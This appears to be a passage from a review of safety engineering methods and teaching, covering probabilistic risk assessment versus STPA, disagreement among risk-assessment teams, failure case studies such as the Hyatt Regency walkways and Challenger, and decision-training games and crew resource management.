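Nuclear engineers combined these methods to estimate the risk of a whole power station. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) was the first major example, and its approach is now called probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of normal cooling. For each event they draw an event tree, which branches according to whether each safeguard works, and they use fault trees to estimate the probability of each branch.

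A simplified branch might start with a loss of normal cooling once in 10 years. Both backup pumps then fail 1 time in 900, and the operators fail to connect another water supply 1 time in 10. This sequence would damage the reactor core about once in 90,000 years. If analysts had treated the pump failures as independent, they would have calculated once in a million years. The analysts add up all the branches that end in core damage. They can then estimate whether the containment building would hold, how much radioactivity would escape, and how many people the wind would expose.

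Every input is uncertain, so analysts usually give each one a range and repeat the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges, which produces a distribution of frequencies instead of one number. Rae and colleagues criticise WASH-1400 for stating some frequencies as 9 in 10 million per reactor per year, which implies that the methods could measure risk that finely.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later applied the approach to five reactors in a study called NUREG-1150. A 2008 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers sets out how to document an assessment so that experts can review it. Engineers can check some of the inputs against failure records, but core damage is too rare for them to check its estimated frequency the same way.

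### Leveson's case against chains of failures

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026), an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to the model of accidents behind all these calculations. Leveson argues that most safety methods treat an accident as a chain of component failures, or of deviations that lead to failures, so engineers try to make the components more reliable or put barriers between the links. In Leveson's view, many accidents happen when every component works as its designers intended.

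Software usually causes harm by following instructions that turn out to be unsafe in a situation its developers did not foresee, rather than by wearing out as a pump does. Many operators now supervise automatic systems instead of controlling the plant directly, and they may act wrongly because of misleading instrument readings. Managers can also weaken several safety barriers at once. At Bhopal in India, where a pesticide plant released toxic gas in 1984, poor maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure had undermined many of the protections. Analysts seldom include such shared causes in fault trees.

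Leveson's main example is an explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands in 2014. Operators were restarting the plant after maintenance and warming a reactor with ethylbenzene, a liquid hydrocarbon. The ethylbenzene reacted unexpectedly with the catalyst and gave off gas. An automatic system closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid from reaching the flare, and this also trapped the gas. The operators kept adding heat, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices. According to Leveson, the safety features worked as designed until the reactor burst.

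Leveson's alternative, system-theoretic process analysis or STPA, treats safety as a problem of control. An analyst could apply its four steps to the Moerdijk restart as follows:

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The losses include injury and a toxic release. One hazard is a reactor pressure higher than the vessel can bear.
2. **Draw the control structure.** Operators and automatic systems send commands for heat, flow and venting, and sensors send information back. Above them, managers provide training and instructions, and regulators inspect the company.
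3. **Look for unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst asks whether it could be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or too late. Adding heat is dangerous if a reaction is already heating the reactor, and closing the gas outlet is dangerous if the pressure is rising.
4. **Work out how each one could happen.** The operators could not see how fast the temperature was rising. They expected alarms and pressure swings during a restart, and they thought the reactor was warming too slowly.

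The analyst turns the answers into requirements, such as displaying the rate of temperature rise and automatically stopping the restart if the temperature rises too fast. Engineers don't need probabilities for any of the steps, and they can begin before they have a detailed design.

The example is easier in hindsight, though. Designers and operators at Moerdijk all believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once supported this, but nobody had repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed. A team using STPA before the accident could have shared that belief and dismissed the danger of adding heat, just as a HAZOP team could have dismissed high temperature. STPA does give the team a specific reason to question the belief, because its last step includes asking what the controllers assume about the process and how they would find out if they were wrong.

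### The defence of quantitative methods

*How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis, 2003) is the best-known reply to critics of calculated risk, and it predates the current argument about STPA. Apostolakis argues that the calculations complement traditional safety rules, that they should inform decisions without dictating them, and that peer review is essential. According to Rae and colleagues, Apostolakis sees the benefits as ranking scenarios, combining knowledge from different disciplines, helping people discuss risks, and showing where more research is needed. They note that Apostolakis does not defend the total risk figure.

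The strongest argument against relying on STPA alone is probably that it can give a manager with a limited budget a long list of unsafe control actions without showing which to fix first. DNV's *Why quantify risks?* makes a similar case for offshore platforms, where fires, explosions, structural failures and helicopter crashes all contribute to the total risk. DNV, a consultancy with an interest in this work, accepts that the results of quantification are very uncertain when there are several safeguards. Leveson proposes judging risk by how well the controls can keep the system within safe limits. This avoids doubtful probabilities, but people still need a way to compare strong and weak controls.

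Defenders can also reply that a good risk assessment already covers much of what Leveson finds missing. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, says analysts must assess dependencies between events and the uncertainty of each factor, and should learn from near misses. Rae and colleagues classify a risk assessment as invalid if it leaves out human, software or organisational causes without saying so. But an analyst who includes software in the fault tree still has to estimate how likely it is to fail, and new programs, unlike valves, have no failure records to base the estimate on.

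Engineers can therefore combine the two approaches more easily than the dispute suggests. They can use STPA to look for scenarios, especially those involving software and people, and use LOPA or fault trees to compare the scenarios for which they have failure data.

### Experiments comparing the methods

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared fault trees, STPA, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts list how each component could fail and what would follow. Twenty-one students at the University of Stuttgart worked in three groups of seven on the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time. For each task, the students had two hours of training in the method and then up to two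 hours to write a list of safety requirements.

| Method | Average share of all requirements listed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |

STPA took longest, but students using it listed about 45% more requirements per minute than students using fault trees, and 10% more than those using FMEA. The STPA students also covered more types of software problem. The students did not find any of the three methods significantly easier to understand or use.

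The experiment is useful evidence about beginners, but it is small. The 21 students worked in groups, whose reports gave only nine results, three for each method. The shares add up to 100%, so they show how much of the groups' combined list came from each method, not how many dangers every group missed. A longer list is not necessarily better. The task also favoured STPA, because Leveson designed it partly for software and fault trees are more useful when the analyst already has a particular accident in mind.

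Leveson reports a comparison by Jamal and colleagues (2022) that used experts and a real fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team studied its carbon dioxide removal system and produced 436 actions. The team did not identify that a gas supply valve needed to close when another unit shut down. The valve later stayed open during such a shutdown, which contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team that did not know about the fire then applied STPA, using only information available before the plant opened. They found the problem with less than half the people and half the time.

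The result is impressive for one system, but the researchers picked a plant where an accident had happened after a HAZOP, so they already knew of a danger that HAZOP had missed. A fair comparison would also need plants where HAZOP had prevented accidents, which are harder to identify because no accident draws attention to them. Leveson, who has most reason to want evidence in favour of STPA, says that very few scientific comparisons exist and that many have weaknesses. One common weakness, according to Leveson, is that they compare experienced HAZOP teams with STPA beginners.

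### When separate teams assess the same plant

It is easier to test whether analysts agree with each other than whether they are right. In the European project ASSURANCE (1998–2001), seven teams from research institutes, a university, a regulator and a consultancy assessed the ammonia store described earlier. They had the same documents, one site visit and a chance to question the owners. Six teams calculated accident frequencies, and the seventh counted the independent barriers that could prevent each accident.

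In the first results, one team estimated that a particular ten-inch pipe would break once in 2,500 years, and another estimated once in 50 million years. Much of the difference came from the teams' assumptions about the pipe's length and hours of use. They assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres, and one team assumed that the plant used the pipe for only 20 hours a year while others assumed continuous use. When Lauridsen and colleagues gave every team the same length and hours, the gap for this pipe fell from a factor of 20,000 to a factor of 6.

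Other gaps remained large even with shared assumptions:

| Accident | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-inch pipe breaks | Once in 1.3 million years | Once in 220,000 years | 6 |
| One of the pressurised tanks ruptures | Once in 2.5 million years | Once in 77,000 years | 33 |
| A ship's tank ruptures | Once in 4.3 million years | Once in 18,000 years | 248 |
| Ship loading arm breaks or disconnects | Once in 77,000 years | Once in 125 years | 615 |
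| Truck loading arm breaks or disconnects | Once in 6.7 million years | Once in 480 years | 14,000 |

The teams used different databases, and sometimes took different numbers from the same one. *The use of generic failure frequencies in QRA* (2006), a Dutch review, notes that analysts most often start from generic figures instead of the plant's own records.

For the truck loading arm, the team with the highest estimate had considered a mechanical break, a defective flange, a badly made connection and a truck driving off while still connected. They could find data only for the mechanical break, so they guessed the frequencies of the other three, and the guesses dominated the result. Without this team, the ratio would have been 40. But a truck could plausibly drive off with the arm attached, and if teams left that out, they might agree more closely on a figure that is too low.

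The teams also disagreed about consequences. Some took a "catastrophic rupture" of the main tank to mean that all the ammonia escaped at once, while others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold it. For a ruptured pressurised tank, their estimates of the distance at which the gas could kill 1% of people ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. A town planner could therefore have drawn very different safety zones depending on which team's estimate they used.

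The teams still agreed on some conclusions. All six that calculated risk found it above the Dutch limit for accidents affecting many people, given the dense, fictitious population that the organisers had added around the store. In the first round, all six also ranked the rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely accident. The team that counted barriers put it among the most likely, because the count did not reflect how strong each barrier was. The six teams' agreement supports the defenders' claim that numbers help people rank dangers even when the totals are unreliable. But after recalculating with the shared assumptions, only four of the six still ranked the truck's tank last, and one team had raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

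Rae and colleagues reviewed this project and similar exercises, in which estimates differed by up to a factor of a million. They argue that a method cannot be accurate if competent teams using it reach such different answers. The problem is most serious when companies compare an estimate with a fixed limit. If the limit is one dangerous fault in a million flight hours and the estimate is 0.8 in a million, an error of more than 0.2 could hide a failure to meet the limit. *Quantitative Risk Assessment* (2011), a book on the method's scientific basis, similarly concludes that the criteria for reliability and validity "are not in general satisfied".

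Rae and colleagues still think that well-conducted assessments probably help people design safer systems, but they found no controlled evidence that assessments with numbers improve safety more than similar analyses without them. Students who calculate a plant's risk once, from data their teacher supplies, will not see this disagreement. A teacher could show it by giving several groups the same drawings and asking each to choose its own assumptions and data.

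### What safety engineering degrees contain

Safety engineers often work across several industries, so their degrees have to cover more topics in less depth. In China, 185 universities and colleges taught safety engineering to undergraduates by 2021. *Chemical process safety education in China* (Motalifu, Tian and colleagues, 2022) describes degrees that teach how accidents start and develop in different industries, and how people prevent, control and respond to them. Universities often specialise in a field such as transport, petroleum or mining. In accredited programmes, Motalifu and colleagues found a course called Chemical Process Safety in 70% of the safety engineering syllabuses, while about 10% of the institutions taught no chemical process safety.

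According to Motalifu and colleagues, graduates of these degrees often know too little about chemical reaction engineering and process control, and may not understand how dangerous a chemical process can be. Every method described here requires that knowledge, because guide words and control diagrams are little use to someone who cannot tell which reactions are possible. Chemical engineers, by contrast, often lack safety training. Nearly 84% of the Chinese institutions teaching chemical engineering had only one process safety course. Chinese universities began offering a combined degree in chemical safety engineering in 2018, and six had one by January 2021.

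Chemical engineering departments in the United States and Canada seem to emphasise finding hazards most when they teach process safety. Ford, Dahm and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023 Timepoint in the Development of Process Safety Education*, asked teachers at 95 institutions how well they expected students to master ten process safety skills. The teachers expected the most mastery in identifying and analysing hazards, and the least in codes and standards.

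Gyenes asked eight universities in several countries how they taught the subject. They reported teaching HAZOP through interactive workshops and assignments, but LOPA only as a general overview. At one, students also carried out a simple quantitative risk assessment with commercial software. Most thought students understood inherently safer design fairly well but might not know much about safety barriers. A general overview is probably enough to teach the multiplication in LOPA, but students need practice with real drawings to notice when an alarm and a control loop share a sensor.

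## Teaching from past failures and near misses

A HAZOP team can miss a danger that nobody in the room has heard of. Studying past accidents is one way to learn about such dangers, so teachers bring them into class. Most students arrive knowing of few accidents. In *Teaching Failure*, Petroski recalls asking seminars of engineering students about a collapse that had been in the news a day or a week earlier, and typically only one or two out of 18 could name it.

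### From one lecture to a whole course

The simplest approach is to spend part of a lecture on one collapse. Teachers can also use cases throughout existing courses, such as statics or concrete design, or offer a whole course in forensic engineering, the investigation of failures, often for a court.

Whole courses on engineering failures are rare. *Forensics and Case Studies in Civil Engineering Education* (Delatte and Rens, 2002) reports that 8 of 87 universities answering a 1989 survey offered one. In a 1998 survey that did not ask about such courses directly, 5 of 112 mentioned one. Civil engineering degrees have little room for another compulsory course, and few teachers have the background to run it. The existing courses are mostly for graduate students because they aim to train investigators, and they include topics such as giving evidence.

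Some courses have students investigate real buildings. At the University of Texas, each student investigates a campus building and presents a report. Delatte and Rens note that the university gets free consulting this way, though its staff should consider the reports carefully before acting on them. At Mississippi State University, where the soil swells and damages houses, students in a final-year foundation design course investigate the damage. The teacher places a story in the local newspaper, and about 35 homeowners apply. The students interview them and pick about ten houses, with three students working on each.

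Teaching cases within existing courses takes less time. *Assessment Results* (Delatte and Bagaka's, 2014) describes a project in which teachers at 12 universities did this. They typically spent four to five hours a semester on cases, though some spent only 20 minutes and others up to seven class periods. Several estimated that preparing a case took one to two hours.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

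One of the most widely taught cases can be introduced as an ordinary exercise. *Experiencing Failure* (Doyle and Nilsson, 2019) describes a lesson at Santa Clara University in which students receive drawings of two designs for hanging a pair of walkways, one above the other, from a roof. In the first design, a steel rod runs from the roof through a beam of the upper walkway and down through a beam of the lower one, and each beam rests on its own nut on the rod. In the second, one rod runs from the roof to the upper beam, and a separate rod hangs from the upper beam and holds the lower one. Students draw each beam by itself and mark the forces on it. The teacher does not say where the drawings come from.

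In the real building, each span of a walkway would have weighed about 40,600 pounds under the full load designers had to assume, including 24,100 pounds of people. Each beam carried half of the span on either side, and two rods shared that weight, so each walkway put about 20,300 pounds on a rod. If one continuous rod supports both walkways, the nut under the upper beam carries only the upper walkway's 20,300 pounds, because the lower walkway's weight goes straight into the rod. If a separate rod hangs the lower walkway from the upper beam, that nut carries the load from both walkways, about 40,700 pounds.

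It is like two people hanging from a rope. If each grips the rope, each person's hands support one body. If the lower person holds the upper one's ankles instead, the upper person's hands support both. The difference is easy to overlook because the top of the rope carries the same weight either way.

The students then load foam models of both designs until the nuts pull through the beams, and the two-rod model fails first. The teacher waits until after this test to show a 13-minute news report on the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, where the second- and fourth-floor walkways fell into a crowded lobby on 17 July 1981. The official report, *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues, 1982), lists 113 dead and 186 injured. A Missouri court later gave the number of deaths as 114.

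The investigators built copies of the connections, tested them to failure and estimated how many people were on the walkways from a videotape shot minutes earlier. For the most heavily loaded connection, their results were roughly as follows:

| Pounds per connection | One rod, as first designed | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Load that designers had to assume | 20,300 | 40,700 |
| Strength expected under the building code | 33,900 | 68,000 |
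| Estimated average strength | 20,500 | 18,600 |
| Highest estimated load that evening | 11,500 | 21,400 |

As built, most of the upper connections could barely hold the weight of the empty walkways, and the added weight of at most 63 people brought them down. The original design would have survived that evening, but it had only about 60% of the strength the code required. A class that stops at the doubled load will therefore miss the earlier mistake in the original design. The third floor walkway, which hung separately and did not fall, was also too weak.

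Responsibility took longer to settle. The steel fabricator had proposed the second rod, and the structural engineers approved its drawings. In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the revocation of the certificates of two engineers and their firm. A state commission had found the project engineer, Daniel Duncan, grossly negligent for a structural drawing and for failing to review the fabricator's drawings. It also found him guilty of misconduct for assuring the architects that the connection was safe without doing the calculations. When a technician at the firm asked about the change, Duncan answered that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". Jack Gillum, whose professional seal was on the structural drawings, was also responsible for Duncan's work and had not made sure that anyone reviewed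 the drawing.

The engineers had another chance to find the mistake when part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction and the owner paid the firm to check the whole atrium. The firm reported that the suspended walkways were satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel.

### What students and teachers report

The largest assessment of failure cases comes from the 12-university project. Delatte and Bagaka's report 718 student responses from seven of the universities. Students gave the highest ratings for professional and ethical responsibility, the wider effects of engineering, the need for lifelong learning, and knowledge of contemporary issues. Focus groups met only at Cleveland State University, without the course teacher present. Participants accurately recalled cases from class and could discuss the causes, which were often human ones such as ignored complaints or poor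 supervision.

Delatte and Bagaka's conclude that the cases are "very effective" at supporting learning outcomes, which goes further than their evidence. The surveys recorded students' opinions and their estimates of what they had learned. They did not measure whether students could find a dangerous connection in an unfamiliar drawing, or whether they checked more carefully once they had jobs. Teachers put questions about the cases in homework and examinations, but the reported conclusions rest on surveys and focus groups, without comparison with students who had not studied the cases. The teachers in the project had also chosen to use cases, so their enthusiasm is not surprising.

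The Santa Clara lesson has the same limits on a smaller scale. Of 85 students, 48 completed the survey and let their answers be used, and 43 of those rated the Hyatt activity at least somewhat helpful. Students rated only two of the course's other 11 activities higher.

### Judging a decision by its outcome

A student who knows that the walkways fell will find the two-rod drawing alarming. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easy to foresee once it is known. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who had learned how an event turned out gave that outcome a higher probability than people who had not, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know.

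Studying past failures can make future engineers overconfident. Students may conclude that they would have noticed the problem, but in practice the drawing would have reached them in a pile of others, with a deadline and no hint that it mattered. The Santa Clara worksheet avoids revealing the disaster, but it still puts the two designs side by side and has students find the difference. Duncan's office had no such prompt, although the technician's question came close to being one.

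Teachers can reduce hindsight bias by asking what a careful checker could have concluded on the day the drawing arrived. At the Hyatt, a checker could have found that the connection did not meet the code, and the firm's own procedures called for a detailed check of such connections. The Missouri Court of Appeals similarly held that the engineers could be disciplined whether or not anything collapsed.

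### Near misses and Challenger

People also misjudge decisions that happen to turn out well. A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA staff and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and rated both differently from the one whose mission failed. In further experiments, people with information about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people without it.

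A near miss can be strong evidence of danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a seal on a rocket is badly designed. A good seal comes back damaged from 1 flight in 100 and never causes a disaster. A bad one suffers damage on 30 flights in 100, and 3 of those 30 end in disaster. A flight now lands safely with a damaged seal. The probability that the design is bad rises from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.27) / (0.1 × 0.27 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 75%.

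An engineer who records only that the flight landed safely would use 0.97 and 1 in place of 0.27 and 0.01. The result is 9.7%, slightly lower than before the flight, so the same flight looks reassuring.

Dillon and Tinsley found that after near misses, people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability. They suggest that the mistake is not mainly one of arithmetic. If that is right, teaching students the formula may not be enough to change what they decide.

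The best-known example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped past rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of the booster rockets. Earlier shuttles had landed safely with damaged O-rings. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying because of the cold, but their managers overruled them.

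In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that people at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol mostly followed their own rules. Each time they found damage to the booster seals, they analysed it, decided that it was acceptable and treated it as normal on later flights. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Engineers took part in it as well as managers, though classes often teach the disaster as a story of honest engineers and reckless managers.

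*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. A class could practise describing near misses as disasters that almost happened. But people differ in which interpretation comes naturally to them, according to *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal*, which surveyed 298 people.

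Employers may have more influence than teachers here. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of in-flight problems on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA was better at recognising near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the projects. The study used historical records, so other changes at NASA could explain part of the pattern.

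### Cases that all end in failure

If every case in a course ends in collapse, students cannot tell which features are warning signs. Suppose 80% of the collapses involved a late design change. That would mean little if 80% of the buildings still standing had late changes too.

Challenger is another example. The night before the launch, engineers discussing the effect of cold considered only the flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no clear pattern because damage had occurred on both cool and warm days. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. All of those had launched in warmer weather, while every launch below 65 °F had produced damage, so much of the evidence was in the flights the engineers had left out.

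Failure cases can also make safety look like the only consideration. Once students know that a choice killed 114 people, the architect's wish for slender walkways and the fabricator's difficulty in making a long threaded rod look trivial. In practice, engineers have to approve most proposed changes, or nothing would get built. A student who learns to object to every change is not much more useful than one who approves them all. Students need to be able to tell which changes require a new calculation, and a course made up of disasters gives them no harmless changes to practise on.

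### Changing how the cases are taught

One remedy is to release the facts in stages. Lawson and Brady, in *Using the Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Case Study in Engineering Education*, describe how one of them teaches the case this way. Students first sketch their own walkways for an unnamed hotel while the teacher, playing the architect, presses for a thin, floating look and sometimes gives deliberately vague instructions. The teacher then reveals the real design and the deaths, followed by seven discoveries from the investigation, and students vote on who was at fault as they go. They usually blame the engineer at first, then lean towards blaming the fabricator when they learn who changed the rods. They shift back when they learn that the engineer had stamped the fabricator's drawings.

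This teaches students not to settle on a culprit too early, and the design exercise lets them experience how other goals compete with safety. It does less to counter hindsight bias, because students know that the walkways fell before they weigh any of the evidence. Lawson and Brady's other version follows the order of events more closely. The teacher first describes the design and construction, leaving out the collapse, while students work on a similar but smaller project of their own.

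The evidence for staged release is thin. Lawson and Brady report an overwhelmingly positive response and full attention in class, but these are teachers' impressions. A direct test would give half a class the facts in their original order and the other half the usual account, then ask both halves to review an unfamiliar set of drawings that contains one dangerous detail.

The easiest way to correct for studying only failures is to include successes, which students in the Cleveland State focus groups asked for. Some courses in the project already discussed the Citicorp tower in New York, where engineers found and repaired a serious weakness before any storm exposed it. Petroski argues that failures generally teach more than successes. He may be right about a single case, since a collapse exposes a flaw that can go unnoticed in a standing building. But studying collapses does not teach students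 how often a warning sign appears in buildings that stand. None of the surveys compared courses that included successes with courses that did not.

Petroski also recommends discussing collapses within days, while experts still disagree about the cause. Students then have to weigh incomplete evidence, as investigators do, although they already know that the structure failed.

The third remedy is to have students investigate failures themselves, as they do in Texas and Mississippi. *Assessing the Use of Failure Case Studies in Civil Engineering Education*, by Elleithy, Choong and Lau, evaluates a lighter version at the University of Nottingham's Malaysia campus, where students choose past failures, research them and write essays. In a survey of 147 students and 12 lecturers, 92% of the students said the work had motivated them to practise ethically, and 75% of the lecturers expected it to have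 that effect.

These are also opinions, and students who have just written an essay on a fatal collapse are unlikely to say that it left their ethics unchanged. Politeness is less likely to explain why 37% said in the survey that the consequences and liabilities engineers face had negatively affected their motivation to enter the profession.

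## Practising safety decisions under pressure

Students who have studied the Hyatt Regency collapse know that an engineer should check a changed connection. Once at work, they may have a deadline, a manager waiting for an answer and a colleague who has already promised that the change is fine. Some teachers therefore have students rehearse such decisions as well as read about them.

In 2013, an explosion at the Williams Olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, killed two people and injured 167. Staff had changed the process configuration without the normally required review, which would have taken time and resources. Stransky, Bodnar and colleagues (2020), in *Authentic process safety decisions in an engineering ethics context*, argue that the right course was clear at many points before the explosion. They suggest that the engineers may have thought of the change as a matter of time and money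 and overlooked that it was also a safety decision.

Experience can encourage engineers to skip safety reviews. Suppose a review takes two days and finds a serious danger in one change out of 200. An engineer who skips it for 20 changes saves 40 working days, and there is about a 90% chance that none of those changes was dangerous. Colleagues also add pressure. Butler-Morton and Bodnar (2026), in *Process Safety Judgments*, cite the 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, where some staff made decisions partly to avoid "flack" from co-workers.

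### Contents Under Pressure

University researchers and Filament Games developed the computer game Contents Under Pressure. The player is a senior engineer at a chemical plant who has an adopted daughter and works with three subordinates, a plant manager and a safety supervisor. The story lasts 15 days and builds to a hurricane. The developers drew on the 2017 accident at the Arkema plant in Crosby, Texas, where unstable chemicals called organic peroxides decomposed and caught fire after Hurricane Harvey flooded the site. Students can play only one story day per calendar day, and each takes roughly 5 to 15 minutes.

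Characters bring problems to the player's office, and the player picks one of two replies. Four meters show the time left in the working day, the plant's safety, the player's reputation and the plant's productivity. In one scene, forecasters expect heavy rain, and the supervisor asks whether the player will prepare for flooding or meet the production quota. Pointing at a reply shows which meters it will move, but not in which direction. If a meter drops too low, the game records a failure, resets the meter to halfway and continues the story. Some consequences appear later. For example, a player who stays late to impress the supervisor learns that they missed dinner with their family.

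Many of the requests are ordinary, such as an invitation to lunch or an employee asking for new gloves, so the player has to notice which ones affect safety. This is an advantage over a course made up of disasters.

### The same students on paper and in the game

Stransky and colleagues tested 148 final-year chemical engineering students at three institutions in autumn 2019. At the start of term, they responded to a written dilemma about a plant in the path of a hurricane. The students could ask employees to volunteer to stay and help, or send everyone home and rely on the plant's construction, which might not prevent an explosion. They rated from 1 to 5 how much various considerations had affected their decision. Later they played the game as homework over three weeks and rated similar considerations as the story went on.

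The researchers sorted the considerations using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's levels of moral reasoning. Concern for oneself is "pre-conventional", concern for people nearby, such as family and co-workers, is "conventional", and concern for the wider public is "post-conventional". The average ratings were:

| Consideration | Written dilemma | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself | 3.66 | 3.88 |
| People nearby | 3.91 | 4.13 |
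| The wider public | 4.64 | 4.28 |

In the written dilemma, students rated the public far above the other considerations. The public still ranked first in the game, but the gap between the highest and lowest ratings shrank from 0.98 to 0.40. Stransky and colleagues conclude that students either recognised the written dilemma as an ethics exercise and gave the answer they thought was right, or sincerely overestimated how well they would behave. In the game, under time pressure and with a supervisor to please, their reasoning was closer to what researchers expect of people their age.

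This reading is plausible, but the study cannot establish it. Every student did the written dilemma first, so the change could also come from several weeks of teaching or from repeatedly rating similar statements. A group that played the game first, or answered the written dilemma twice, would have helped separate these explanations. The scales also differed, since students rated how much impact a consideration had in the written dilemma, but how relevant it was in the game.

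The researchers also compared three pairs of questions that they judged to be almost the same in both versions. Ratings for the public fell from 4.78 to 4.08, ratings for co-workers fell from 4.74 to 4.29, and ratings for oneself hardly changed. On these questions, students rated both the public and their colleagues as less relevant, rather than shifting their concern from the public to their colleagues. The pairs were not very close, though. For co-workers, the written question was about employees getting hurt on unfamiliar equipment, while the one in the game was about co-workers dying in the hurricane.

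A larger problem is that nobody knows how these students would behave in a real plant. The game rewards players for keeping all four meters high, so a player who worries about reputation may only be trying to score well. The ratings also measure players' reasons rather than their choices, and an engineer who sends everyone home out of concern for co-workers has not necessarily made a bad choice. The researchers, their universities and Filament Games jointly own the game and may profit from it.

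*A retrospective analysis on the impacts of an immersive digital environment* (Stransky, Bassett and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to having a control group. It compared 181 students whose course included the game with 109 who had only traditional teaching, and both groups took the written test before and after. Reasoning changed significantly more among the students who had played. The researchers did not assign students to the groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

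### How playing changed students' priorities

Stransky, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Immersive Training on Senior Chemical Engineering Students*, asked 187 final-year students to rank five things in a chemical plant from most important (1) to least important (5), before and after playing the game. Before the game, the average ranks were 1.11 for safety, 2.70 for productivity, 3.05 for budget, 3.90 for time and 4.23 for personal relationships.

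An average rank of 1.11 means that at least about nine in ten students put safety first. The researchers doubt that this predicts behaviour, since students in a process safety course know which answer the teacher hopes for. The average also leaves almost no room for improvement, so the ranking could hardly have measured any increase in students' concern for safety due to the game.

After the game, students ranked personal relationships much higher, budget lower, and safety slightly lower. There was no control group, and in a ranking one item can rise only if another falls, so the small drop for safety may mean little. The researchers see the rise of relationships as a sign that students had noticed how much other people affect these decisions. This awareness could help an engineer resist pressure from a colleague or make the engineer more likely to give in, and the ranking can't show which.

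### Students and practising engineers

Interviews show more of the reasoning. Butler-Morton and Bodnar presented five scenarios to chemical engineering students and to practitioners who had worked on process safety. Their abstract lists 11 students and 17 practitioners, but the analysis covers 12 and 15, partly because one person recruited as a practitioner was actually a student on a work placement.

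In one scenario, a storm has stretched the team, and the participant, as manager, has put an employee called Emily on unfamiliar equipment. She is in hospital with bad burns, and the head of the plant asks how the participant is dealing with it. One possible reply is that the participant is following protocol, and the other is that Emily can have as much time as she needs. The researchers classified 128 answers to the scenarios by the kind of reasoning behind them:

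| Reasoning | Students | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| No clear reason, or only a rule or instruction | 36% | 8% |
| Put one consideration ahead of others | 45% | 39% |
| Saw a solution from experience | 20% | 53% |

Students often chose a reply by its tone. One rejected the reply about protocol because it "sounds really harsh" and found the other too soft. Practitioners more often talked about what would happen next. One said that following protocol was not a good enough answer, because the protocol might have missed the danger and would need another look. Another, considering whether to run a unit through the night with two people injured, proposed a solution that neither reply included, saying that if the unit needs ten people and has eight, the company must either find two more or accept that the work will take longer.

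The classification partly determines the result, because using past experience is one of the signs of the most advanced category and practitioners have more experience to use. The researchers also did not judge whether the practitioners' decisions were safer, and some scenarios, such as whether to have lunch with an employee, have little to do with accidents. The interviews do support practice in working out the next step, including steps that nobody has offered as an option.

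### Crew training in aviation

Aviation has a much longer record of rehearsing decisions. Crew resource management (CRM) trains flight crews to communicate, share work and question each other's decisions. A junior pilot might practise telling a captain that the aircraft is too low. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines 16 evaluations. Participants liked the training, rating it about 4 out of 5. It had large effects on their attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on their knowledge.

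It is less clear whether crew resource management (CRM) training prevents accidents. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) reviewed 28 published accounts from aviation, medicine and other fields, and described the training's true impact as still undetermined. The US Navy has a long record to check, having introduced CRM in the late 1980s. Every naval aviator must complete ground training and an evaluated flight, real or simulated, once a year.

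*An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* (O'Connor, Jones and colleagues, 2012) found that naval aviators thought the training useful and generally knew its content. However, they tended to believe that they performed as well in an emergency as in normal flight, even though they recognised that other people did not. For this reason, the paper recommends more teaching about stress.

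One study examined 238 serious accidents involving fighters, other tactical aircraft and helicopters between 1997 and 2007. Each had caused a death, a permanent total disability, the loss of the aircraft or more than a million dollars of damage. At least one failure of crew skills had contributed to 69% of them. The accident rate varied from year to year no more than chance would explain, so there was no sign that training in crew skills was reducing it.

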